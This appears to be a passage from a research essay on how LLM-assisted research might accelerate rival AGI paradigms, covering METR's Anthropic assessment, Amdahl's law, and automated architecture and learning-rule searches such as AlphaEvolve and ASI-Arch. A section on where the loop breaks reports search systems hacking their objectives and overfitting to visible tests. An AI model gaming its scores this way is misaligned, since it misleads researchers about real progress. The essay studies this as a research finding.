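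The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. Mythos had a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Ord argues that without this jump, the line is only 1.4 times as steep as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a poster on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in a similar way and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, but are the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted.

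A different objection matters more for rival paradigms. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are LLMs trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed an acceleration of about the same size only a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread of short posts that began in 2024), nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit coding agents with the later acceleration when nobody credited them with the earlier one, since agents were not good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic got large-scale reasoning training to work later than OpenAI did.

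Epoch AI's analysis of several capability measures somewhat supports this. Two separate trends described the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models, although one further measure showed no acceleration.

If nostalgebraist is right, much of the doubling at Anthropic comes from a better way of training LLMs, which does not help a researcher modeling the cortex. METR's staff had seen Anthropic's reinforcement learning data when they put AI's share at 80%, and outside critics have not, which is a reason to give METR's view more weight. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. A multiplier between 1.3 and 2 for Anthropic's research seems a fair reading, but a multiplier of 12 does not.

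Even so, those numbers surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He has since said he was seriously wrong.

### What the agents do all day

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude leads rather than assists with. At the start of 2026, Claude did almost none of the work from end to end. By August it did about a quarter under human supervision, according to Rodriguez. The writer Benjamin Todd projected from this trend that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year, though this is a long extrapolation from a few months of data. METR's interviewees said the speed-up still comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, though there are signs that AI working alone will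 soon contribute more.

Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, Tom's Hardware reports. In May 2026, it succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer now produces eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

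Kwa (2026) derived the more than twofold gain mentioned earlier from an eightfold rise in the amount of code. Every standard economic model that Kwa tried implies a gain of that size, provided that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Commenters were less sure. One considered the case where research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. By the same arithmetic, an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken seven-eighths of that time.

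It presumably wasn't. So either much of the new code is worth less than the old, or researchers now write code instead of doing other work, for instance by trying ten ideas when they would once have thought hard and tried one. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Another commenter on Kwa's argument said they could now test product ideas faster, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

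Data from inside OpenAI and Google look less dramatic than Anthropic's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses them to criticise the common practice of forecasting AI progress from the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Among OpenAI's staff, the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend on METR's benchmark would predict. Naam attributes this to real research being messier than tasks a computer can grade.

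Naam's data and METR's assessment are compatible, because AI could be doubling the pace of progress on checkable tasks while improving more slowly at the messy parts of research. Broad progress favours LLMs, but a doubling confined to checkable work looks more like the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues described, which gives a rival paradigm its best chance of overtaking them.

### Which gains a rival paradigm can use

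A simple formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, shows why large gains on some tasks can produce a small gain overall. If AI makes a share $p$ of a field's work $f$ times faster and leaves the rest alone, the field as a whole moves faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/f}$$

If AI can do five days' work in a ten-day project five times faster, those five days shrink to one and the project takes six days, a speedup of 1.67 times. If AI can speed up only two of the ten days by the same factor, the project takes 8.4 days, a speedup of 1.19 times. Even if AI did those two days of work instantly, the speedup would be only 1.25 times.

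The formula also suggests how Anthropic's staff could report a twelvefold gain while the company doubles its pace. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster and does nothing for the other half, the work as a whole gets done 1.85 times faster. Employees who answer a quick poll may well be thinking of the half where AI helps.

For a rival paradigm, $p$ depends on how much of the gain at an LLM company comes from work that the rival's researchers also do. Nobody has published this breakdown, so the sorting below is a judgement. The transformer in the last row is the network design behind nearly all LLMs, and a kernel is a small program that runs one of a network's basic operations on a chip.

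| Work that AI speeds up | Use to a rival paradigm |
|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | High |
| Setting up and running experiments | High, if the experiments run on computers |
| Reading and summarising papers | High, perhaps highest for brain-like designs, which draw on neuroscience as well as computing |
| Making training code faster | Mixed, because the skill carries over but most of the finished code doesn't |
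| Producing data for later stages of LLM training, and grading models' answers | Low |
| Tuning transformer kernels | Low, unless the rival uses transformers too |

Training code is a borderline case. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A model that can do this could presumably also speed up the training code of a model-based reinforcement learning agent. But someone would have to ask it to, and the code Claude has already improved doesn't help whoever trains that agent.

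Suppose AI makes 60% of LLM research five times faster, and that two-thirds of this work is general and the rest is specific to LLMs. LLM research then speeds up by a factor of 1.92. A rival that can use only the general part gets five times faster on 40% of its work, so it speeds up by a factor of 1.47 but still falls behind LLMs.

In the race above where LLMs were half a year ahead, the rival would need a multiplier 22% higher than the LLMs' to overtake them. If AI makes 60% of LLM research five times faster, it would have to make about 72% of the rival's research five times faster.

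AI could speed up more of a research project when the experiments take seconds on an ordinary computer than when they require large training runs. An LLM researcher may wait weeks for a large run, and an AI assistant can shorten that wait only by improving the code or the method. However, METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

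AI might speed up work on brain-like AGI a little or a lot. Coding is a small part of the job for researchers still trying to work out the cortex's learning algorithm, so faster coding would help them little. An AI that could read the neuroscience literature and identify which of the dozens of conflicting theories is right would help enormously, but that is much harder than summarising the literature.

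### Who has the tools

Coding agents are sold to the public, so a small group working on a rival paradigm can buy the same ones as everyone else. Anthropic's economic research team studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

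A group working on a rival paradigm outside the LLM companies cannot buy the unreleased model that Anthropic's staff were using when they reported a twelvefold gain. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says that AI companies also run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. The figure is loose, but a company with its own data centres can run many more agents on a problem than a university group can. The gap is smaller if the rival's researchers work inside an LLM company, where they might have the same models but would have to compete with LLM teams for time on them.

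The closest estimate of a multiplier for people outside the LLM companies comes from a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May. The median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording. The median estimate for speed was a factor of 3. METR expected the speed gain to be larger than the value gain, since people also use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing. On a question worded the same way for each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

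These are self-reports, with the same problems as the Slack polls, and METR itself gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. They still suggest that a good part of the benefit comes from general technical help, which would be just as useful to people building a rival paradigm.

### A case outside language models

LLMs helped build AlexNot, an AI system with no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe it as an experiment in purely symbolic AI, an older approach in which a system works with explicit rules and programs. They write that "the Claude family assisted with code and research".

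AlexNot was tested on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help. AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts with candidate programs, alters and recombines them, and keeps those that describe the examples most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors for basic notions such as movement and counting guide the search. A person can read the final program and see what rule the system has inferred.

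AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles. Case and Danger compare this with the three best scores from the 2025 contest, but those were on a private set of puzzles, so the comparison is rough. AlexNot needs about 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. They put this at over 5,000 times cheaper than those contest entries. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, AlexNot scored 31.53%.

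AlexNot is not a contender in the race to superintelligence, and Case and Danger see it as a proof of concept. They say they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI, and would like to see hybrids of symbolic AI and neural networks. They also sketch ways for LLMs to turn themselves into such hybrids, which would blur the line between LLMs and their rivals.

But AlexNot does show that LLMs can help with research in a paradigm that shares almost nothing with them. It was a two-person project with cheap experiments, the kind of project where the formula predicts an assistant will help most. AlexNot doesn't report how much time Claude saved or whether the project would have happened without it, so the multiplier could have been 1.1 or 5.

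None of the studies described here measures the multiplier in AI research outside LLMs. The detailed figures on the use of agents in AI research come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which build LLMs. If about half of the gain at Anthropic came from general work, and researchers on a rival paradigm had equally good tools, a multiplier of 1.8 for LLM research would mean about 1.4 for theirs. It would be lower if they used the weaker tools sold to the public. These estimates for rivals are guesses, but they are large enough to support the claim that LLM progress makes a rival arrive sooner, though not the claim that it makes the rival arrive first.

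Better measurements are possible. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether LLMs had raised the rate of discovery. Counting discoveries avoids relying on a company's benchmarks or its employees' impressions, but it would be hard for brain-like AGI because the discovery that matters most would happen only once. METR's 2025 trial is a better template. A laboratory that trains model-based reinforcement learning agents could list its upcoming tasks, choose at random which ones its researchers may use AI for, and time how long each task takes.

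## How language-model agents search for new architectures and learning algorithms

Coding assistants save researchers time, but the researchers still have to decide what to try. Since 2025, several groups have let LLMs decide this too, by having them propose changes to an AI system's design, test each change and build on the ones that work. If these searches could invent new learning algorithms, better LLMs would help develop rival paradigms by contributing ideas as well as labour. So far the searches have produced better settings, new components and a few new learning rules, but no new paradigm.

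### The search loop

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind. A user of AlphaEvolve describes a problem, supplies a starting program, usually a naive one, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt.
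2. An LLM reads the prompt and proposes a change to the code. A fast model, Gemini Flash, supplies a large number of ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, supplies more considered ones.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The program goes into the database with its score, and later proposals can start from it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the LLM supplying the mutations. Random edits to a program nearly always break it, whereas an LLM's edits usually run, so the search wastes far fewer trials. The LLM's weights don't change, and all the progress accumulates in the database of programs.

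Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the LLM that powers it. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, and a chip has to split each multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them, which made the matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Google DeepMind says this sort of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

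The same loop can find new results. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer for about 75% and improved on it for 20%. It also found a method that beat a 1969 algorithm for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. According to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, AlphaEvolve has been generally available to the company's cloud customers since July 2026, so people working on a rival paradigm can use it too.

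How much such a search could help them depends on how far its discoveries lie from the program it started with. There are roughly four distances:

1. A tuned setting changes a number, or makes the same computation run faster.
2. A new component adds or replaces a part of the system, which still learns in the same way.
3. A new learning rule changes how experience turns into adjustments to the system's weights.
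4. A new paradigm changes the basic learning method and the architecture together, as a move from LLMs to brain-like AGI would.

The Gemini result is a tuned setting. The faster kernel produces the same output as the old one, so it doesn't change what Gemini learns.

### Searches that improve language models

OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released Autoresearch, the simplest of these searches, in early 2026. It gives a coding agent one GPU and the training code of a small language model. The agent can change anything in that code, but each version trains for exactly five minutes, as Garry's List explains, and then gets a score for how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. When he applied all 20 to a larger but still small model, the training time fell by 11%, from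 2.02 hours to 1.80.

adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, goes through the log of one overnight session. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its weights. The agent also changed the number of layers, and it noticed that one part of the network lacked regularisation, a standard guard against extreme weights. Skilled people had maintained that code for months without spotting the gap. It was a good catch, but the improvements were nearly all tuned settings.

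Other agents search for new architectures. A transformer compares each new word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step. Linear attention designs avoid this by updating a fixed-size memory as the model processes the text, but they retain less of the earlier text. Researchers have published dozens of variants, which makes linear attention a convenient area for an agent to search.

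*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system whose agents improved DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers. One agent writes a new layer, another trains the resulting model and fixes bugs, and a third compares the result with earlier ones and records lessons. The agents can also consult about 150 notes on the ideas in some 100 published papers. ASI-Arch first tried its designs on models with 20 million weights, and 1,350 of its 1,773 trials beat DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 of those at 340 million weights, counted 105 as state of the art at that size, and trained five at 1.3 billion.

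The five finalists improved only slightly on DeltaNet. Over 14 tests, the best averaged 52.0% against DeltaNet's 51.0%, and the weakest gained 0.07 points. Mamba2, the strongest human-designed alternative in the comparison, gained 0.34 points. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 42% more memory. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the finalists used more computation, which may explain part of their lead.

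ASI-Arch's discoveries are new components, mostly gates and routers that control how much information flows along short-range and long-range paths. Xu and colleagues had an LLM classify the source of each idea, and it attributed about 52% to published papers, 38% to lessons from earlier trials and only 10% to the model's own originality. Among the 105 best designs, the original share was 6.6%. The team considers this the right behaviour in such a specialised field. That is fair if the aim is a better DeltaNet, but it does not suggest that ASI-Arch would find a different paradigm. Its lessons did transfer to three other efficient architectures, improving them by 0.14 to 2.05 points. A successor, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), applies the same approach to architectures, training data and training algorithms.

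The strongest recent search of this type used a much better LLM. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra and gave each a grounding in a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. In each round, the system chose one agent to propose an idea, favouring those with a good record but giving the others turns too. Two reviewers checked the proposal, and if it passed, another agent wrote the code and trained the model. Over 80 rounds, 63 candidates reached full evaluation.

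The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to a 2026 design called Gated DeltaNet-2. The original memory's output depends on the query, while the new memory contributes the same background information to every query. When their combined prediction is wrong, the system corrects the background memory first, then adjusts the original memory to fix the remaining error. Four agents contributed to the design. One proposed the extra memory, building on a published precedent, and another used its knowledge of adaptive filters to rescale the corrections. A later version that corrected the memories in the opposite order did worse on two of the three measures, and an agent used that result to work out the winning order.

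This looks a lot like ordinary cumulative research, and it produced a new component. The 16 backgrounds seem to have helped, since the search without them reached about half the score and stopped improving after round 22. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so luck may account for some of the gap. But if the result holds up, LLM agents settle on a narrow range of ideas by default, and simply changing the prompt can widen it.

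### Searches for learning rules

Better linear attention mainly helps LLMs. Better reinforcement learning would do more for rival paradigms that learn from reward.

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete update rules, but banned the mechanisms that most human-designed rules depend on. These included bootstrapping, in which an agent trains its estimate of future reward to match its own later estimates. They tested each rule by using it to train agents from scratch on five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a cheetah run. Rules that scored at least as well as the average of the current population replaced its weakest members.

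After ten generations and a final round of tuning, the best rules were competitive with standard algorithms such as PPO and SAC. These are new learning rules, probably because of the ban. They could still differ only so much from existing algorithms, because people had fixed the agent's network, the training loop and the optimiser (the procedure that applies each adjustment to the weights).

The choice of LLM mattered a lot. On a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect score, GPT-5.2's final rules scored between 0.65 and 0.69 before tuning, and Claude's between 0.37 and 0.47. Two searches per model is weak evidence, but it fits the acceleration objection well. If the quality of the LLM largely determines what the search finds, improvements in LLMs also improve the search for a rival's learning rule.

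*RLDiscover* (2026) evolves the standard algorithms instead of banning them. Its searches found new ways to measure an agent's errors and to set the targets it learns from, and in some cases the improved algorithm completed a task on which the original had failed. Similar combinations of changes turned up in independent searches and helped on other tasks, so they are unlikely to be flukes. The underlying algorithms are still recognisable, so these changes are closer to new components than to new learning rules.

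The most impressive machine-discovered learning rule came from meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, rather than from an LLM. A Google DeepMind team published it in the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). Normally a person writes the formula that determines how an agent adjusts its weights. Here a second neural network, the meta-network, replaces that formula. It starts out random, so at first it doesn't help the agents learn. Hundreds of agents practise in different environments under its guidance, while the system calculates which small changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better. The system then makes those changes and repeats the process.

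The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified. Over time, these predictions came to carry useful information, such as signs that a large reward was coming. A rule learned on 57 Atari games also worked in two new collections of environments, and a later version, trained on 103 environments, worked on other unfamiliar games. The rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, and they improved as the team added more varied training environments.

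Oh and colleagues reached this new learning rule from a random starting point instead of from the literature. Their result also somewhat weakens the acceleration objection. Work like this needs environments, chips and a way to calculate the right changes to the rule, and DeepMind could presumably have done it if LLMs had never existed. An LLM can help write the surrounding code, but a push on LLMs would not do much to speed up a search in which they don't propose any of the rules.

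### Searches for the rules that animals use

The LLM-driven search that has come closest to brain-like AGI used AlphaEvolve to find programs that learn the way people, monkeys, rats and flies do. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) uses five datasets from experiments in which a subject repeatedly chooses between a few options and gets rewards that change over time. For example, people pressed one of four keys for points, and flies chose between two smells.

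Each candidate program takes the subject's last choice, the reward that followed and the contents of the program's memory, and outputs a probability for each possible next choice. The evaluator gives higher scores to programs that assigned high probabilities to the subject's actual choices.

After up to 100,000 steps per run, the best programs predicted choices more accurately than the leading hand-made model on all five datasets, by about 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Overall they did about as well as neural networks. They were also close to unreadable, scoring nearly 13 times as high as the hand-made models on a measure of how hard a program is to understand. So the team ran the search again, rewarding simplicity as long as accuracy stayed above a minimum. The simplest programs from this search were simpler than the hand-made models, and the great majority still predicted better.

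Some of the programs were surprising. The one for the four-key experiment replaces its estimate of how good the chosen option is with the latest reward, rather than updating it gradually as textbook models do. Its estimates for the other three options drift towards the recent average. This implies that a good reward on the last turn should make people repeat their choice, but good rewards before that should make them more likely to switch. The team went back to the data and found that pattern.

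This learning rule is new as a description of how people learn. The search is a small example of the kind of help that would matter most to brain-like AGI, because it used data to choose between theories instead of summarising them. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by automating some of the checks that human modellers usually do.

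These programs are still very far from capturing how the cortex learns. They choose between two, three or four options and are scored on how well they predict an animal's choices, which doesn't require the ability to learn anything difficult. The programs for different experiments also differ considerably, so there is no sign yet of a general algorithm behind them. Kasenberg and colleagues warn that even an accurate program may not correspond to what the brain does, and they treat their programs as hypotheses for scientists to test, for instance against recordings of neurons.

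### What a search costs

A small group could run most of these searches. The table gives the size of four of them. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model trains on.

| Search | What it could change | Trials | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Anything in a small model's training code | 700 | Two days of five-minute runs |
| ASI-Arch | The attention layer | 1,773 | About 20,000 GPU-hours |
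| Team of 16 agents | How the attention layer stores and retrieves information | 63 | 63 training runs, each on about 13.5 billion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning without the standard mechanisms | The update rule | 24 per population in each of ten generations | About 1,200 GPU-hours per search |

On the rough assumption that a GPU rents for $2 an hour, ASI-Arch used about $40,000 of computing and each reinforcement learning search about $2,400, not counting LLM fees. A university laboratory or a start-up working on brain-like designs could afford that. But the searches are cheap because the models are tiny. Checking whether a discovery still works in a model the size of Gemini would cost vastly more, and few organisations could pay for it.

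### Where the loop breaks

Results from small models are an unreliable guide to large ones. Context-First DeltaNet is a good example because Liu and colleagues tested it so thoroughly. During the search, the new design raised the score for retrieval, the ability to find a fact in a long text, by 21 points. In the full test at the same model size, the gain was 4 points. At 1.3 billion weights, it was 0.4 points, small enough that it could be noise.

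Much of that drop occurred before the model was made any larger. The search used a quick substitute for the real test, with only 64 examples per task at each text length, and did not have the model write out its answers. Picking the best of 63 candidates on a rough score also tends to favor a lucky one. The discovery was still real, although the measure that had made it look most promising was a poor guide to where it would help. On common-sense questions, the new design was slightly worse than its predecessor in the small model but 1.9 points better in the large one.

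Clark's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) describes a similar case from Anthropic, the company he co-founded. A team of agents beat the company's own baseline for supervising AI systems, but the techniques they found did not transfer to a production model. Karpathy's 20 improvements did transfer to a larger model, though that model was still small.

A search that screens ideas on tiny models would also discard any improvement that helps mainly at large scale, and evidence from Cunningham and colleagues suggests that many improvements do. This reverse problem may be worse, because nobody would notice what was lost.

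The loop will also exploit any flaw in the score. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Novikov, a developer of AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, recalls that FunSearch tried to hack its objective instead of solving the problem. In architecture search, the obvious cheat is a design that lets the model see the words it is supposed to predict. ASI-Arch guards against this by changing the later words in a text and checking that the model's processing of the earlier ones stays the same. It also discards any design whose training loss, a measure of prediction error, falls more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that such a large gain must come from cheating. The assumption is sensible, but ASI-Arch would also discard a real improvement of that size.

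Some gaming is less blatant. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 searches by four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They rescored the winning programs for programming-contest problems on hidden tests. For two of the four systems, at least 30% of the apparent successes were overfitted, meaning that the programs suited the visible tests and not the problem. On one contest problem, a system's visible score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

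The study also found that much of the effort in these searches repeats earlier work. About 30% of the lines of code the LLMs added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The LLMs' most common change was to adjust a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from partway through searches on mathematical problems and had a conventional optimiser adjust only the numbers in them, with 24 attempts per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat everything the LLM-driven search found afterwards. The LLMs in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, are weaker than today's best, and each search had only 100 rounds. Still, the repetition appeared with all five LLMs tested, so it is probably not specific to one model.

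People also decide in advance what the loop can search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) criticizes AlphaEvolve and similar systems for this, because the LLM only suggests candidates and people design the rest of the search. Writing the evaluator can be hard work too. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes expert users of AlphaEvolve spending many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it to valid solutions. Perhaps people can draft an evaluator in hours but need months to close its loopholes.

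These limits are loosening. Early programs for designing neural networks chose from a menu of parts that people had written, while ASI-Arch can write any layer. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the LLM also decides which variations to search, and a conventional algorithm then works through them. Xu and colleagues replaced their hand-picked notes on the literature with notes compiled by an AI, and the search did about as well. The limits that come from the LLM's own habits are harder to remove than a fixed menu of parts. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that LLMs tend to propose a narrow set of designs familiar from their training data, so it uses a separate algorithm that favours variety to set the broad direction of the search.

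The biggest obstacle for a rival paradigm may be that these searches compare new candidates with strong existing models. ASI-Arch dropped any design that did not beat DeltaNet after a short training run, and the 16 agents earned credit only for beating the best model so far. An early version of a brain-like algorithm would almost certainly lose to a design that people have refined for years, so either search would abandon it. Sygkounas and colleagues avoided this by banning the established mechanisms and comparing the new rules with one another. A search for a new paradigm would need to do something similar, and it would need a score that could measure progress long before the new system beat an LLM at anything.

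## Whether automated research can find a new paradigm

In AlphaEvolve and similar searches, people choose the problem and write the code that scores the answers. To find a new paradigm, someone also has to guess what kind of learning algorithm might work better, and recognise its promise while it still works badly. LLMs can save researchers time even if they can't do this themselves. If they can, a decades-long search might end within a few years.

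### Research tool or researcher

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes responds to people who predict that LLM agents will discover the next paradigm by themselves. He thinks LLMs will probably be helpful tools, like PyTorch and Google, but he doesn't think they will get good enough to work autonomously as human researchers do. He also isn't sure he cares, because he wants to discuss what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

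Byrnes wrote that in 2025, before most of the evidence below existed, but his broader view has hardly changed. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that someone will eventually reverse-engineer the cortex's learning algorithm or reinvent something similar. Byrnes (2026), the edition dated 4 December, reuses the earlier account of the main threat with minor updates.

Byrnes had already debated the point around the end of 2024 with people who expect AI to automate AI research soon, under the LessWrong question "What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines?" One participant's forecast started from RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning. The participant expected AI systems to master these problems soon and, after closing a few remaining gaps, to speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold.

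Byrnes replied that the RE-Bench problems are much more straightforward than inventing a paradigm. He argued that if AGI requires new concepts, AI systems could soon automate the less important part of AI research, such as making code run faster, while leaving the search for new concepts to people. Another participant thought that AI systems will improve more slowly at skills that benchmarks don't measure, because developers get no quick feedback on those skills.

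Others rejected the sharp line between old and new paradigms. One commenter asked its defenders whether the difference was a matter of degree and, if so, how to measure it. The commenters Carl and Radford argued that novelty comes in degrees and that automating research engineering would also speed up the search for a new paradigm. Another suggestion was that published computer science and neuroscience contain an "innovation overhang", a stock of leads that nobody has had time to follow. On this view, automated researchers could try forgotten ideas on modern hardware, and a few would work even if most failed. A participant called Helm-Burger went further and wrote that the algorithms needed for AGI are "hinted at by existing neuroscience data".

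A defender of the distinction answered that LLMs have done many things people thought they couldn't, but that this doesn't make RE-Bench scores a good predictor of whether they can invent new concepts. That seems right, and it is compatible with what Carl and Radford said, because a system that never has an original idea can still help people test their own ideas.

### A rough model of discovery

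Suppose researchers test $n$ ideas a year. Each has a probability $q$ of being the seed of a new paradigm, and if it is, they have a probability $r$ of noticing when they test it. The rate of discovery is then

$$\lambda = n\,q\,r$$

and the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. The table uses invented numbers. In its last two rows, people carry on as in the first row while agents also search on their own, so the two rates add up.

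| Search | Ideas tested per year | Chance an idea is right | Chance of noticing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 40 years |
| People with AI doing the engineering | 180 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 22 years |
| People, plus agents with these figures | 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 20 years |
| People, plus agents that notice as often as people do | 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 | 6.7 years |

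Even if Byrnes is right that LLMs are only tools, they can shorten the wait a lot. The increase from 100 ideas to 180 is based on the speedup in a real engineering task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. That speedup is relative to an older model, so the speedup relative to using no AI would presumably be larger.

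Work on a rival paradigm may benefit more than this because, as a commenter in the LessWrong debate pointed out, testing many strange ideas on tiny models mostly takes researchers' time rather than computing power.

Agents that work alone test fifty times as many ideas as the people in the third row, but they only double the rate of discovery, because their ideas are ten times worse and they miss four-fifths of the successes that people would catch. If their judgement matched people's, the wait would fall from 20 years to under seven. If their ideas never differ enough from familiar designs, $q$ is zero and adding more agents will not help.

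### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents judge their own ideas. In what they call shadow evaluations, agents tackled the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Human researchers who had written the papers, and had already spent months on the same problems, graded the results.

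One question was about the structure of the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data gets data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits, and web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Beforehand, the median prediction among twelve of the project's collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

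Engineering problems didn't stop the agents. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were reasonable too. Both sets of authors said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

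The agents ran into trouble when they tested those ideas. They started with the most ambitious ones, tried them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but once the first method gave some basic positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they failed, and settled on a paper reporting that such signals don't help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

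Like the searches that keep only the highest-scoring candidates, these agents would probably discard an early version of a brain-like algorithm because its first results would be weak.

The AI reviewers flagged many of the faults that the human graders later found. In up to fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI judge of research could lead to quick progress, because developers could use it to train agents by reinforcement learning. It isn't clear that they have found such a judge, because every draft was poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

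Two questions is a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different agent program, produced nearly all the same failures, so the failures aren't specific to one model or set of tools. Both questions were far less open than "find a better learning algorithm than the transformer's", which makes the result more discouraging for an automated search for paradigms, though stronger models have since come out.

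### Newer models

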